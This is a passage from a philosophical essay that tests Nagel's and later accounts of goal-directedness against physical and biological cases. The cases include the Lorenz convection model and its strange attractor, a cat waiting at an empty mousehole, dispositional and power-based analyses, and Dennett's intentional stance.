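The path with the least action rises to 4.9 metres, and Newton's laws give the same path. The ball doesn't have to "know" where it will be after two seconds to take this path, because the person doing the calculation supplies the endpoint. If the catcher grabs the ball after one second, the principle applies equally well to the shorter flight, with the new endpoint, and the ball does nothing to make up for the interruption. The principle also applies to a ball that misses the catcher's hand. Since every motion satisfies the principle, satisfying it can't be what makes something goal-directed.

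"Least" is also slightly misleading. In general the action only has to be stationary, which means that very small changes to the path make almost no difference to it, and some real paths don't have the least action. For the ball, requiring a stationary action leads to the equation

m d²h/dt² = −mg

which is Newton's law for a falling body. The two formulations allow the same motions and forbid the same ones, so they give the same answer about which variables are independent.

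Suppes lists, among Nagel's arguments against treating teleological explanation as peculiar to biology, the point that physicists can correctly state classical mechanics in teleological language. A related argument compares the search for stable motions in mechanics with the biologist's interest in persistence. Both arguments count against inferring that a science is special because its vocabulary is. They also create a difficulty for the claim that goal-directedness is relative to a body of knowledge. One physicist could learn mechanics from Newton's equations and another from Hamilton's principle, yet both would know the same laws. If the formulation mattered, a ball would have a goal relative to one textbook and none relative to the other. Defenders of the claim therefore have to make goal-directedness relative to the laws people know, regardless of how they state them.

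## The Lorenz weather model: chaos and strange attractors

A pendulum comes to rest in a single state, and the amount of water in the blood stays within a narrow range. Other systems end up in a region of possible states and keep moving within it forever. The best-known example is a small model of heated fluid that Edward Lorenz (1963) used in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* to study whether the weather could be forecast far ahead. Published applications of Nagel's conditions to chaos are hard to find, so we have to work out from his wording whether this model meets them.

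### The three equations

Imagine a layer of fluid heated from below. If the bottom is only slightly warmer than the top, the fluid stays still and heat simply spreads upward through it. If the difference is larger, warm fluid rises, cold fluid sinks, and the layer turns over in rolls. Lorenz took equations that the meteorologist Barry Saltzman had derived for this motion and cut them down to three variables. X is proportional to the strength of the motion, and its sign gives the direction in which the rolls turn. Y is proportional to the difference in temperature between the rising and the sinking fluid. Z measures how far the temperature departs from a steady decrease with height. They change over time as follows:

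dX/dt = σ (Y − X)

dY/dt = X (ρ − Z) − Y

dZ/dt = XY − βZ

The number σ is the ratio of the fluid's viscosity to its thermal diffusivity (how readily heat spreads through it), ρ is the temperature difference as a multiple of the value at which convection begins, and β depends on the shape of the rolls. (Lorenz wrote r and b for ρ and β.) The usual values are σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3. Time is in scaled units that depend on the fluid and the depth of the layer.

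Lorenz's equations are a weather model only in a loose sense. He warned that they left out too much to be expected to resemble strong convection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) uses "faithful model assumption" for the idea that a model's possible states match those of the real system, and warns that the assumption looks inadequate for nonlinear models like this one. Whatever Nagel's conditions imply about the equations therefore does not automatically apply to the atmosphere.

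The equations have three steady states. In one, the fluid is still, with X, Y and Z all zero. In the other two, it turns over at a constant rate, in opposite directions, with X and Y both at 8.49 or both at −8.49 and Z at 27. Lorenz started his simulation close to the still state and ran it in steps of 0.01 time units. The convection grew, overshot and reversed, and by step 85 the system was near one of the two states of steady convection. It circled that state in slowly widening loops until about step 1650, then crossed over to the other. From then on it went back and forth, making one or more loops on each side before crossing, in no regular order. On a graph, the loops form two wings like a butterfly's.

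### Shrinking volumes and separating paths

Each set of values for X, Y and Z is a point in three-dimensional space, and the equations give every point a path. Take a small ball of points and follow all of them at once. The volume V they occupy changes at a rate that depends only on σ and β:

dV/dt = −(σ + 1 + β) V = −(41/3) V

The volume therefore falls to about a millionth of its size in one time unit, wherever the ball starts. A single loop takes about 0.7 time units, in which the volume shrinks to 0.00007 of its starting size.

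Many of the points in the ball move apart, though one might expect them to get closer together. Lorenz showed this by recording the highest value that Z reached on each loop. He found that each peak almost exactly determined the next, and he replaced the relation between them with a simpler rule for a number M between 0 and 1. The rule doubles M and, if M was more than a half, subtracts the result from 2. The table shows what happens to two starting values that differ by a thousandth.

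| Loops completed | Start at 0.200 | Start at 0.201 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.201 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.400 | 0.392 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.800 | 0.864 | 0.064 |
| 9 | 0.400 | 0.912 | 0.512 |

The gap doubles on every loop until it is about as large as the numbers themselves. The usual measure of this growth is the largest *Lyapunov exponent*, the number λ for which a small gap grows on average as

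gap at time t ≈ (gap at the start) × e^(λt)

If a gap doubles every 0.7 time units, λ is about 1. This figure is rough because Lorenz's rule is a simplification. Direct numerical estimates of λ for the three equations are about 0.9, which gives a doubling time of nearly 0.8 time units.

The two results are compatible because the ball changes shape as it shrinks. Over one time unit, it stretches on average to about two and a half times its length in one direction and becomes about two million times thinner in another. Along the direction of motion, its size stays the same on average, because a point slightly ahead of another on the same path stays ahead by the same amount of time. The ball becomes a thin ribbon, and points at its opposite ends are farther apart than before.

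The ribbon can't keep getting longer in a straight line, because the paths stay within a bounded region. It folds over, then stretches and folds again. The two wings look like surfaces that merge at the bottom, but two different paths can never merge, because each state has only one future and one past. Lorenz concluded that each apparent surface must be an infinite stack of surfaces lying extremely close together. He thought the evidence for this was strong but did not claim to have proved it. In 1999, Warwick Tucker proved with the help of a computer that the equations do have an attractor of this sort. The name "strange attractor" comes from a 1971 paper by David Ruelle and Floris Takens.

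### Pushes off the attractor and along it

The model is plastic. Paths that Lorenz started far from the two wings soon reached them. A few starting points are exceptions. For instance, UC Santa Cruz's *Lorenz equations* points out that if X and Y are both exactly zero, they remain zero and Z dies away. The fluid then stays still unless something stirs it, however slightly.

Persistence depends on the direction of the push. If a push knocks the state off the wings, the system compensates almost at once, because this is the direction in which the ball became two million times thinner. A push along the wings and across the direction of motion grows instead. A push of a thousandth of a unit becomes a difference of about one unit after about eight time units, and before long the disturbed system may be on the left wing when it would otherwise have been on the right, though it is still on the attractor.

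In one respect the model is more persistent than a marble in a bowl, which a hard enough push can knock out. Lorenz showed that every path in the model ends up in the same bounded region, however far away it starts. With the usual parameter values, the state's distance from the point (0, 0, 38) shrinks whenever the state lies outside a certain ellipsoid, so the state returns to the region even after an enormous push.

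### Independent variables on a thin sheet

The model meets the independence condition on its plainest reading. Its three equations are laws of succession, which govern how the values change over time, so they rule out no combination of values at a single moment. In Lorenz's first run, for example, X was 9.3 and Y was 19.2 at step 30. At step 50, X was almost the same, at 9.7, but Y was −6.7, which means that warm fluid was sinking.

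Once the system has reached the attractor, the values no longer vary independently in practice. Lorenz found that, to the accuracy of his printed figures, Y and Z together leave only one possible value for X over much of their range, and two over the rest. This is very close to what Sommerhoff and Nagel were looking for. The laws allow any triple of values, but the triples that occur in the long run lie on a thin sheet, much as the rates of healthy kidneys and muscles lie on a line. If goal-directedness is the difference between what the laws allow and what the system does, then a pan of heated fluid is goal-directed to a considerable degree.

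The model fails if Nagel's condition requires the deflecting variables to be independent of the restoring ones, because the state fixes every rate of change. When X is 9.7 and Y is −6.7, for example, X must be falling at 164 units per unit of time. But these rates also depend on σ, ρ and β, which describe a particular fluid, heater and set of rolls, just as the pull on a pendulum depends on its string. Nagel makes an exception for links that a system's own arrangement produces, so we can set those numbers aside, and the model passes again, for the same reason the marble does.

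It is clearer that the convection model fails Nagel's 1961 rule that each variable should belong to a different part of the system. X, Y and Z all describe the same layer of fluid, and nobody could remove the part that has Y and leave the part that has X. A defender of Nagel who uses this rule to exclude the marble can exclude the convection model too.

### What the goal would be

It is hard to say what goal the model has, if it has one. The goal can't be a single state, because the system never stays in one. Given enough time, it returns arbitrarily close to states it has visited before, but it always moves away again.

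That alone doesn't settle the question. The goal of the blood system was already a range of values, and an engine with a governor holds its speed only within limits. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness*, by Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, allows a goal to be a set of acceptable states "similar to an attractor" and gives the example of a human body temperature between about 35 and 40 degrees.

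Heylighen writes in *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014) that the only true equilibrium for a living organism is death. He defines an attractor as a region that a system can enter but not leave, so the system can keep moving inside it. Constant motion within the butterfly-shaped Lorenz attractor therefore doesn't prevent the attractor from being a goal.

The butterfly still differs from the band of temperatures. A physiologist can say why 35 to 40 degrees matters without first watching where body temperature goes, because cells stop working properly outside that range. Nobody has a comparable reason for picking out the butterfly. We can find its shape only by running the equations and seeing where the paths go, and it includes states in which the rolls turn one way and states in which they turn the other. Saying that the fluid's goal is to stay on its attractor comes close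 to saying that the fluid aims to do whatever it does in the long run.

The puzzle is clearer when the heating is weaker. The table compares ρ = 28 with ρ = 14, using Lorenz's equation for small disturbances of steady convection.

| | ρ = 14 | ρ = 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady convection | X = Y = ±5.89, Z = 13 | X = Y = ±8.49, Z = 27 |
| Volume left after one time unit | About a millionth | About a millionth |
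| A small push away from steady convection | Halves about every 1.8 time units | Doubles about every 7.4 time units |
| Long run | Settles into steady convection | Never settles |

Steady convection becomes unstable when ρ rises above 24.74. At ρ = 14, the fluid settles into one of the two steady states from almost every starting point, much like a marble in a bowl with two hollows. Nagel's independence condition gives the same result at ρ = 14 and ρ = 28, because the variables, the parts and the form of the equations are the same. Anyone who thinks the fluid has a goal at 14 but not at 28 must therefore be relying on the kind of end state it reaches.

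Chaos can also occur without an attractor. A double pendulum is one pendulum hanging from the end of another, and Wikipedia's *Chaos theory* lists it among the simplest systems with chaotic solutions. Without friction, its energy stays constant. A cloud of starting states stretches and folds as it does in Lorenz's model, but it keeps its volume, so the paths don't gather anywhere. If a push adds a joule of energy, the pendulum keeps it, so the pendulum is neither plastic nor persistent. With friction, both bobs end up hanging straight down, and the equilibrium problem returns. Whatever makes Lorenz's fluid look goal-directed comes from the loss of energy that draws its paths together, not from the chaos.

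### Attractors as goals

In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, Heylighen proposes that a goal is a far-from-equilibrium attractor. An attractor's *basin* is the set of surrounding states from which the system moves to the attractor. If a disturbance leaves the system in the same basin, the system compensates automatically. Heylighen argues that this explains plasticity, persistence and negative feedback together, without appealing to intentions or future causes.

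The words "far-from-equilibrium" are meant to exclude the marble. Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021), in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, contrast a ball that comes to rest at the bottom of a pit with a state that takes a continuing supply of energy to reach and maintain. The same difference in energy separated Watt's engine from the block on a spring. They also allow a goal to be a stable pattern in time, which a system can maintain while constantly changing.

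Lorenz's fluid seems to qualify, because it convects only while the heater is on and its attractor is a lasting pattern. But the same reasoning implies that soup simmering on a stove has a goal, and few people will find that easier to accept than a marble with a goal. Heylighen could answer that the stove supplies the energy and the soup does nothing to keep it coming, whereas a woodpecker finds its own food. That would exclude the soup, but also the steam engine, because people have to supply its coal.

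Busseniers and colleagues require more than an attractor. The system's parts must work together, and the direction must appear to come from the system, as it does when a boat zigzags against the wind but not when the wind carries a leaf along. *A Matter of Time* (2026) adds that some courses of events must preserve the system's organisation while others lead to its breakdown. No path in Lorenz's equations leads to a breakdown. Much of the distinction between organisms and soup depends on these added conditions, so an attractor alone can't make something goal-directed.

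*Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) objects that Heylighen's energy requirement is too restrictive. It studies Lenia, a computer simulation in which moving patterns behave rather like small creatures. The patterns meet many of the classic criteria for goal-directedness, but the requirement excludes them because nothing in the simulation clearly corresponds to energy. The paper suggests ranking systems by the complexity of their attractors and basins, which would put the ball in a bowl on the same scale as Lenia's patterns. One property it mentions is the attractor's dimension, which is zero for a ball at rest and slightly more than two for Lorenz's butterfly.

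Dimension would be a poor measure by itself. A governed engine that holds a constant speed has a single state as its attractor, which has dimension zero. If a badly chosen spring makes the speed oscillate in a regular cycle, the attractor has dimension one, and if the oscillation became chaotic, the dimension would be higher still. The dimension would therefore increase as the engine got worse at holding its speed. The paper names several other properties but leaves open whether the geometry of basins can provide a measure at all.

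Attractors that hold a system forever pose a further difficulty. In the formal model of agents in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014), an individual that reaches its goal stays there, but a woodpecker that has eaten its grub flies off. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, therefore treat goals as *transient* attractors, which shape an animal's behaviour for a time and then give way to others. They require an action to have a beginning that distinguishes it by its goal, adjustments along the way, and an ending that makes sense in terms of the goal, such as success or giving up.

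The fluid circles one steady state for a while and then the other, but each state repels nearby paths, so the loops widen from the start and the wings of the butterfly are not transient attractors. The fluid changes sides after a loop on which Z rises above about 38.5, and this change doesn't correspond to reaching a goal or abandoning one. Barandiaran and Rama also place convection cells among the simpler structures that a flow of energy sustains, and contrast them with living systems, which produce their own parts.

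The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach rejects the identification of goals with attractors. In the abstract of an essay on how physical systems can have goals, he writes that goals have qualities that attractor states lack, and that they belong to systems that can represent, choose, commit to and pursue them. A reader complained in the essay's online forum that the text never returns to attractors, so Bach makes the claim without much of an argument. The case of the sick animal supports it. The animal's damaged kidneys move the attractor, so if the goal is the attractor, the goal moves too. A system's attractor is wherever its dynamics lead, so a system whose goal was its attractor could not make mistakes.

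Nagel would have objected that Bach's alternative seems to exclude tadpoles and kidneys, which don't obviously represent or choose anything. Beni and Friston (2024) accept a graded version of it in *Carving teleology at its joints*. They recognise rudimentary kinds of goal-directedness throughout nature, but reserve goals in the full sense for systems that model the consequences of their actions. On their view, people can have such goals but "the weather cannot".

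They are also among the few who mention Nagel and the weather in the same paper. They say his view requires plasticity and persistence, and covers every process that restores an equilibrium. This omits his independence condition, which he adopted to avoid that result. They exclude the weather because it doesn't look ahead, but Nagel could not have used that reason without also denying that tadpoles have goals.

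### Laws without forecasts

Lorenz's model is chaotic but deterministic, because exactly one course of events follows from each exact state. Some people take chaos to show that nature is not deterministic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to confusing determinism with predictability. The model's equations are also lawlike in form, because they give the future of every state, including those that never occur.

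Someone with imperfect measurements cannot use the equations to forecast far ahead. If errors double every 0.8 time units, measuring ten times more accurately extends the useful forecast by only about two and a half time units. In a damped pendulum the errors shrink, so even rough measurements are enough to predict where the bob will be in an hour. Lorenz concluded that nobody can precisely forecast the sufficiently distant weather without knowing the present conditions exactly, though he could not say whether "distant" meant a few days or a few centuries.

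We can be confident that the system will soon be on the attractor even if we know nothing about its starting state. But even if we know that state to six decimal places, we will eventually be no better able to predict where on the attractor the system is than if we knew nothing about it. Nagel's translation of goal statements into claims about what *would* happen after a disturbance therefore still works for the attractor as a whole, and fails only for claims about particular states on it.

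Suppes argued in the 1990s that for some chaotic systems, observations of limited accuracy fit a deterministic law and a random process equally well, however many observations there are. If he was right, scientists might never learn which sort of law governs such a system. They could still apply Nagel's condition without knowing, because both descriptions can allow the same combinations of values even if they differ about what happens next.

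A different kind of ignorance could affect whether an investigator judged the fluid goal-directed. Lorenz remarked that someone who had never seen the equations could work out a forecasting scheme from his graphs, predicting each peak of Z from the one before. Suppose she had only the record of a long run, with the early steps missing. She would notice that Y and Z nearly always fix X, and might well take this for a law of coexistence like the gas law. Given that belief, the three variables would not be independent, and she would have to deny that the fluid was goal-directed. A single run started away from the wings would refute the supposed law. She could try to arrange one with a tank of fluid, but nobody can restart the Earth's atmosphere from a chosen state.

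## A cat at an empty mousehole: goals that are never reached

Animals and machines often fail to reach their goals, unlike Lorenz's fluid, which cannot miss its attractor. In 1963 Israel Scheffler, whose objection to Braithwaite's reliance on past success was discussed earlier, described a cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole. Most people would say the cat is trying to catch a mouse, even if it gives up after an hour.

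If having a goal means reaching it from various starting points and despite disturbances, a cat waiting at an empty mousehole has no goal. Tugby quotes the philosopher Lowell Nissen, who called such definitions "trial and success" theories and complained that they ignore "the large amount of behavior directed to goals never reached". Chemists may even search for an element that doesn't exist, a goal they can't reach from any starting point.

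Scheffler saw that Braithwaite could drop the requirement of success, but then it is unclear what makes catching a mouse the cat's goal, since its crouching would fit the goal of catching a bird equally well. Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals. Tugby gives the example of his baby son, who must sometimes have cried at night while his parents slept through it. He might have been crying for milk, for play or for a cuddle. If having a goal consists in a pattern of behaviour that ends in a certain state, and the behaviour never reaches that state, then no fact about the behaviour, known or unknown, makes one of these answers right.

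### A machine that overshoots

The light-following machine in the 1943 feedback paper, whose swings grow until it misses, fails although its target is in plain view. A small model with invented numbers shows how little separates it from a machine that works. Let e be the angle between the machine's heading and a stationary light, and suppose that at each step the machine turns towards the light by k times that angle. The new error is then

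(1 − k) e

| Step | Error if k = 0.5 | Error if k = 1.5 | Error if k = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10° | 10° | 10° |
| 1 | 5° | −5° | −12° |
| 2 | 2.5° | 2.5° | 14.4° |
| 3 | 1.25° | −1.25° | −17.3° |
| 4 | 0.6° | 0.6° | 20.7° |

With k = 2.2 the machine turns the right way every time but overshoots, so it is farther off after each turn. It settles on the light only if it starts out pointing exactly at it, so it is neither plastic nor persistent. Yet it has the same sensor and wiring as the other machines and differs only in how strongly it responds.

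Rosenblueth and colleagues explain that too little damping makes the feedback positive at certain frequencies of oscillation. They reserve the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by negative feedback, so strictly speaking their machine stops behaving teleologically just when it begins to miss. They still write that it will "miss the goal", and the reader knows that the light is the goal because they began by supposing that somebody designed the machine to hit it. Nagel's programme rules out that kind of appeal to a designer.

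### If a mouse appeared

In 1976, Andrew Woodfield considered repairing this view, which he didn't hold himself, by appealing to what the animal would have done in other circumstances. The cat caught nothing, but if a mouse had appeared, the cat would have chased and caught it. Likewise, Scheffler's dog, trapped in a cave and pawing at the door, would have left if the door had opened. These conditionals don't mention goals or intentions, and Nagel had used one himself when he remarked on what the kidneys would have done if the blood had contained more water.

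The repair makes goals depend on lawlike generalisations in a second way. Nobody can tell just by watching this cat this afternoon that it would have pounced if a mouse had come out. People believe it would have because they accept the lawlike generalisation that hungry cats crouching at holes pounce on mice that come out.

Nagel's independence condition requires that known laws of nature leave certain variables free, while the conditional about the mouse requires a generalisation linking the mouse's appearance to the pounce. These requirements are compatible if we distinguish laws of nature from facts about how a system is built, as we did for the steam engine. Mechanics and chemistry alone don't imply that anything pounces on mice, but together with a description of the cat and its present state they may imply that this cat would pounce if a mouse appeared. A definition of goal-directedness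 could therefore require both, as long as generalisations about cats are not laws of nature. The blood example needed the same assumption about generalisations in physiology.

Discoveries also affect this route differently. Suppose a biologist finds that waiting cats pounce on anything mouse-sized that darts out of a hole, including a dead leaf. The conditional about the mouse is still true, so the cat still has a goal. But there is now a true conditional about leaves as well, which gives us a rival candidate for what the goal is.

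The repair does not help the overshooting machine, which already has a light in front of it. To make it succeed, we have to change the machine itself, for example by lowering k to 1.5. Once we allow such changes, it is hard to say which ones to exclude. The steam engine with the backwards governor lever would also hold a steady speed if somebody refitted the lever. A defender could answer that the overshooting machine at least turns the right way at every step, while the misfitted governor never does. But then the test for having a goal is the direction of each correction, and no longer the outcome.

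### Fragile dishes and distracted cats

Tugby points out that philosophers met the same difficulties when they tried to define dispositions. A disposition is a property, such as fragility or solubility, that we describe by what a thing would do. On the simple definition, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. Similarly, the cat's crouching is directed at catching a mouse if and only if the cat would catch a mouse if one appeared. The table lists counterexamples to the two definitions side by side.

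| What goes wrong | With a disposition | With a goal |
|---|---|---|
| The test removes the property (a "fink") | A wire is live, but a device cuts the power the instant a conductor touches it | The cat is after a mouse, but the moment one appears its owner offers salmon and it loses interest |
| Something outside blocks the result (an "antidote") | A pile of uranium is disposed to a runaway chain reaction, but boron rods absorb the radiation | A hawk is out to kill, but its prey casts odd shadows that disorient it |
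| The result comes about without the property (a "mimicker") | A foam dish isn't fragile, but the noise it makes when struck drives a bystander to tear it apart | The cat isn't waiting for cream, but would go after a bowl of cream if one appeared |

Critics of Nagel found some of these cases before C. B. Martin published the example of the wire in 1994. In 1981, Nissen described someone who really does mean to unlock a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating.

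In 1997 David Lewis proposed an amendment that deals with the wire by requiring the internal property underlying a disposition to last long enough for the disposition to show itself. For the cat, the question becomes what would happen if a mouse appeared *and* the cat kept certain psychological and physical properties until the chase was over. The salmon then no longer matters, because it works by changing the cat. But the amendment doesn't help with the shadows, which leave the hawk as it was, just as the rods leave the uranium. It doesn't exclude the cream either.

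Woodfield's own formula added that no obstacles should be present. The definition needs this condition, but we have to say what an obstacle is, and we could never list them all. If an obstacle is anything that would prevent the outcome, the definition means only that the outcome would occur unless something stopped it, which is true of any outcome. A cat asleep on a sofa would also be catching mice if nothing, such as sleep, prevented it. We also can't add that the cat's goal must not change in the meantime, because "goal" is the word we are trying to define. Asking about "ideal" conditions is circular in the same way, since we need to know what the dog in the cave wants before we can say whether bitter cold outside the door is ideal.

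Tugby thinks the record on both sides is bad enough to justify trying something else, though he doesn't claim to have proved that no counterfactual definition can work.

### Goal-directedness as a power

His own proposal reverses the order of explanation and holds that the cat would pounce because it is directed at the mouse. On this view, being goal-directed is a power of the system, a real property that no description in other terms can replace. A power is directed at a certain result whether or not the result ever occurs, just as salt is soluble even if it never meets water. A goal-directed power is also plastic and persistent.

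Failure is then unsurprising, since any power can meet with interference. Tugby borrows from the philosopher Nick Kroll the principle that a process directed at an end would reach that end if it continued without interruption. "Without interruption" sounds very like Woodfield's "no obstacles", but Tugby treats the principle as a consequence of being directed at an end and leaves directedness itself undefined. Some critics complain that this primitive directedness is no easier to understand than the dispositions it was supposed to explain.

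If powers determine how things behave, the conditionals and the cat's goal depend on what the cat is like, not on any law outside it. A biologist would still need generalisations about cats to find out which powers cats have.

I think the proposal deals better with failure than with multiple goals. Tugby answers the second problem by identifying the goal with whatever result the system's characteristic powers are directed towards. But a cat has the power to catch mice, catch birds and lap up cream, and it has all three while it crouches. Tugby separates latent goals from active ones. A missile in its bay is latently directed at targets, and it starts actively seeking one only after launch. So the power to catch mice must be the active one here. But a cat may also crouch to catch birds, and we still need to know what makes this crouching an exercise of its power to catch mice rather than its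 power to catch birds.

Impossible goals are a problem for accounts that explain goals in terms of powers or conditionals. The philosopher Douglas Ehring imagined a man, Smith, who tries to accelerate a spaceship beyond the speed of light. The laws of nature allow no circumstances in which Smith succeeds, and it sounds odd to say he has a power to do it. Tugby suggests that a power might be directed at a *type* of outcome that the laws never allow to occur. He concedes that we may need a separate account for goals that are logically impossible, such as proving a false theorem. The example also shows that a discovery about the laws need not change what someone's goal was. Someone who tried to outrun light in 1890 had that goal, even though Einstein's 1905 theory showed that the attempt was hopeless.

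### Behaviour that occurs because of where it leads

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor (not the Richard Taylor who thought talk of purpose superfluous) tried to build the goal into the laws themselves. In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), he held that behaviour is goal-directed if it follows a law of this form:

whenever the situation is such that B is required for G, B occurs

B is a piece of behaviour and G is the goal. An ordinary law about cats would describe the situation by its smells and sounds and by the state of the cat's nerves. A teleological law describes it by the behaviour needed to reach the goal. It is already a fact about the present situation that only B will lead to G, so no later event has to act on an earlier one. Teleological laws also give a system a natural direction, and we look for a special explanation only when the system departs from that direction.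 The law of inertia, by contrast, favours no direction of motion over any other.

Taylor's claim was about the most basic laws governing behaviour. If physiologists derived everything a cat does from laws that mention no goals, the teleological law would not be basic, and the cat's behaviour would not be purposive in Taylor's sense. He thought the evidence of the time could not settle whether this would happen. For Nagel, research into how a plant bends towards light does not undermine the claim that the plant has a goal, but on Taylor's view the corresponding research on cats could show that the cat never had one.

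The physiologist Denis Noble objected in 1967 that any situation that requires B for G also has an ordinary description, and that a law could connect that description directly to B. If so, a mechanical law is always available, and Taylor needs some other reason for calling the teleological one basic. A milder version of Taylor's view would accept a teleological law as long as it groups cases that no single mechanical law covers. Crouching at a hole, creeping through grass and waiting on a wall involve different muscles and different cues, but the law "cats do what catching prey requires" covers all three.

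When the hole is empty, however, no behaviour can count as required for catching a mouse, because none would catch one. We could say instead that the cat does what it *thinks* is required. This follows the idea in *Folk-Psychological Explanations* that a thinking system does what it thinks will bring about what it wants. The cat then has a definite goal, because if it wants a mouse and thinks one is in the hole, it is waiting for a mouse rather than a bird. But this account relies on wanting and thinking, which Nagel had tried to leave out, and it gives no goal to the overshooting machine.

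"Required" is also too strong where a mouse exists, as the cat might have caught it just as well from behind a chair. Larry Wright, who gave the example of the plankton, changed the wording in *Teleological Explanations* (1976). On his account, an animal does B for the sake of G if two things are true:

1. B tends to bring about G.
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

A tendency can fail on a particular occasion, so on Wright's account the cat can still be after a mouse when the hole is empty. The account also handles the rival goals well, since crouching at a mousehole doesn't tend to produce cream and seldom produces birds. But if the owner regularly brings cream when the cat waits by the hole, crouching tends to bring about cream as well as mice, and we have to use the second condition to decide between them. The owner can test it by stopping the cream for a month and seeing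 whether the cat still waits there.

Whether a behavior "tends" to bring about a result depends on which cases we count. If no mouse has ever lived in the house, crouching at this particular hole doesn't tend to catch mice. We have to count crouching at holes in general, and somebody has to choose that class. The overshooting machine is a harder case, since a turn of 2.2 times the error always leaves it farther from the light. Wright's account gives it no goal unless we count it with better machines of the same design.

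It is also unclear how a tendency can be the reason for a particular act of crouching. The usual answer is that learning or natural selection preserved crouching because it brought mice in the past. On this answer, the cat's goal depends on history. A perfect copy of the cat, assembled by accident this morning, would crouch at the hole in the same way but wouldn't be after a mouse. On the system-property view, the copy would have the same goal as the original. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, contrasts two recent approaches, one that treats explanation by goals as a kind of causal explanation and one that treats it as non-causal. Nahas himself holds that a goal must belong to an agent, meaning a system that pursues a particular way of life. This explains why cats have goals and light-following machines don't, but catching mice and catching birds are both part of a cat's way of life,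 so the problem of multiple goals remains.

### Replies for a defender of reduction

A defender of reduction can first ask for conditionals about what would make the cat *stop* crouching, because "If cream appeared, the cat would go after it" doesn't connect the cream with what the cat is doing now. The cat would presumably leave if someone scrubbed away the smell of mice and sealed the hole, but it would stay if someone threw out all the cream in the house. This test is close to Wright's second condition, but it concerns only how the cat is organised at present, so the accidental copy would pass too.

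These tests may not narrow the goal down to mice, because the cat might wait in the same way for anything small that rustles. The defender can accept that the cat's goal is then only to catch something small that rustles. Tugby finds it intuitive that there is a definite fact about the goal in such cases, but that intuition can be doubted. A crying baby, for example, may want relief without there being any fact about whether it wants milk or a cuddle.

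The salmon and the shadows need a different reply. The philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed in 2008 that a thing has a disposition if it would give the response in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. An owner would have salmon ready in few of the cases where a mouse might appear, so the cat meets this condition. Tugby calls this one of the more promising proposals but notes a worry that the definition may again turn out to be trivial, depending on what "suitable" means. The proposal also can't account for Smith, who fails in every case.

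The defender might also give up on definitions but keep reduction, claiming only that two cats exactly alike in their parts and surroundings, and subject to the same laws, would have the same goals. Similarly, nobody has found a perfect definition of fragility, but materials scientists explain why glass shatters by its bonds and tiny cracks, and few of them think fragility is something beyond these. Tugby accepts that the powers of a system may depend on the powers of its parts, though he denies that this amounts to reduction, so he and the defender would have little left to disagree about. But Nagel had promised to translate each statement about a goal into a statement about causes, and nobody has yet produced a translation of "the cat is waiting for a mouse" that avoids the counterexamples.

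## A thermostat, a lectern and a chess program: Dennett's intentional stance

If we suppose that a cat at a mousehole wants a mouse and thinks there is one inside, we can predict much of its behaviour. It will probably keep still, and it will pounce if something comes out. Nagel wanted to translate such suppositions into claims about causes. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) instead asked how well they predict. He argued that if treating a system as a rational agent predicts its behaviour "reliably and voluminously", then the system really has beliefs and desires, and there is nothing more to having them.

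He called this method of prediction the "intentional stance". Philosophers use "intentional" for states that are about something, as a belief may be about a mouse. It doesn't mean "deliberate" here. He recalls in Philosophy Now that when he tried out the first version on his colleagues in a seminar, all but one attacked it.

### Three ways to predict a chess program

To predict a chess computer's next move from the *physical stance*, one would find out the state of every component and apply the laws of physics. A cook takes the same stance when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The method should always work in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation for a chess computer before the game was over.

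From the *design stance*, one ignores the physics and assumes that the machine does what its makers designed it to do. Someone who has read the chess program might know that it looks four moves ahead and picks the line that wins the most material. Dennett's everyday example is an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell from the dial when it will ring, without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. These predictions fail if the machine breaks, and one has to go back to physics to find out what a clock does when filled with liquid helium.

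Someone taking the *intentional stance* ignores the program as well. A human opponent assumes that the computer wants to win and knows the rules and the position, then looks for good moves it could make. A typical position allows around thirty legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are reasonable. She may predict that the computer won't take her knight, because doing so would lose it a rook a few moves later.

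Dennett gives rules for deciding which beliefs and desires to attribute to a system. The observer assumes that it believes the truths that are relevant to its interests and available from its experience, and that it has the desires it ought to have, such as a person's desires for food, comfort and survival. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a lie. Dennett thinks the method works on most mammals, which helps people design traps for them, and on birds, spiders and even clams. A grower whose orchard gets late spring storms can use it to choose apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to ground but is sometimes tricked into taking a worse one.

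### The lectern, the marble and the thermostat

Since the stance works on lightning, one may suspect that it works on everything. Dennett tests it on the lectern in his lecture room. He supposes that the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would not move, and the lectern doesn't.

Dennett disqualifies the lectern because the intentional stance predicts only what everybody already knew, that it would do nothing. He chose its belief and desire to fit that. The description also fails when circumstances change. An agent that wanted to be at the centre of the world would try to get back if two porters carried it into the corridor. The lectern would stay there, and anyone defending the description would have to add that it now believes the corridor is the centre.

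The intentional stance works slightly better for a marble in a bowl. Crediting the marble with a wish to be at the bottom predicts where it will end up, wherever it starts and however we flick it. But much of what the wish predicts is wrong. An agent that wanted to be at the bottom would stop on getting there, whereas the marble repeatedly rolls through and up the other side. An agent stuck in a dent halfway down would try to climb out, whereas the marble stays there. And physics predicts where the marble is at every moment from only its current position and motion, the shape of the bowl and the friction. Dennett doesn't discuss marbles, but he says that even in the worst cases on his list the strategy works "at least a little bit". On his view, then, the marble differs from the woodpecker in degree, and there is no missing condition to look for.

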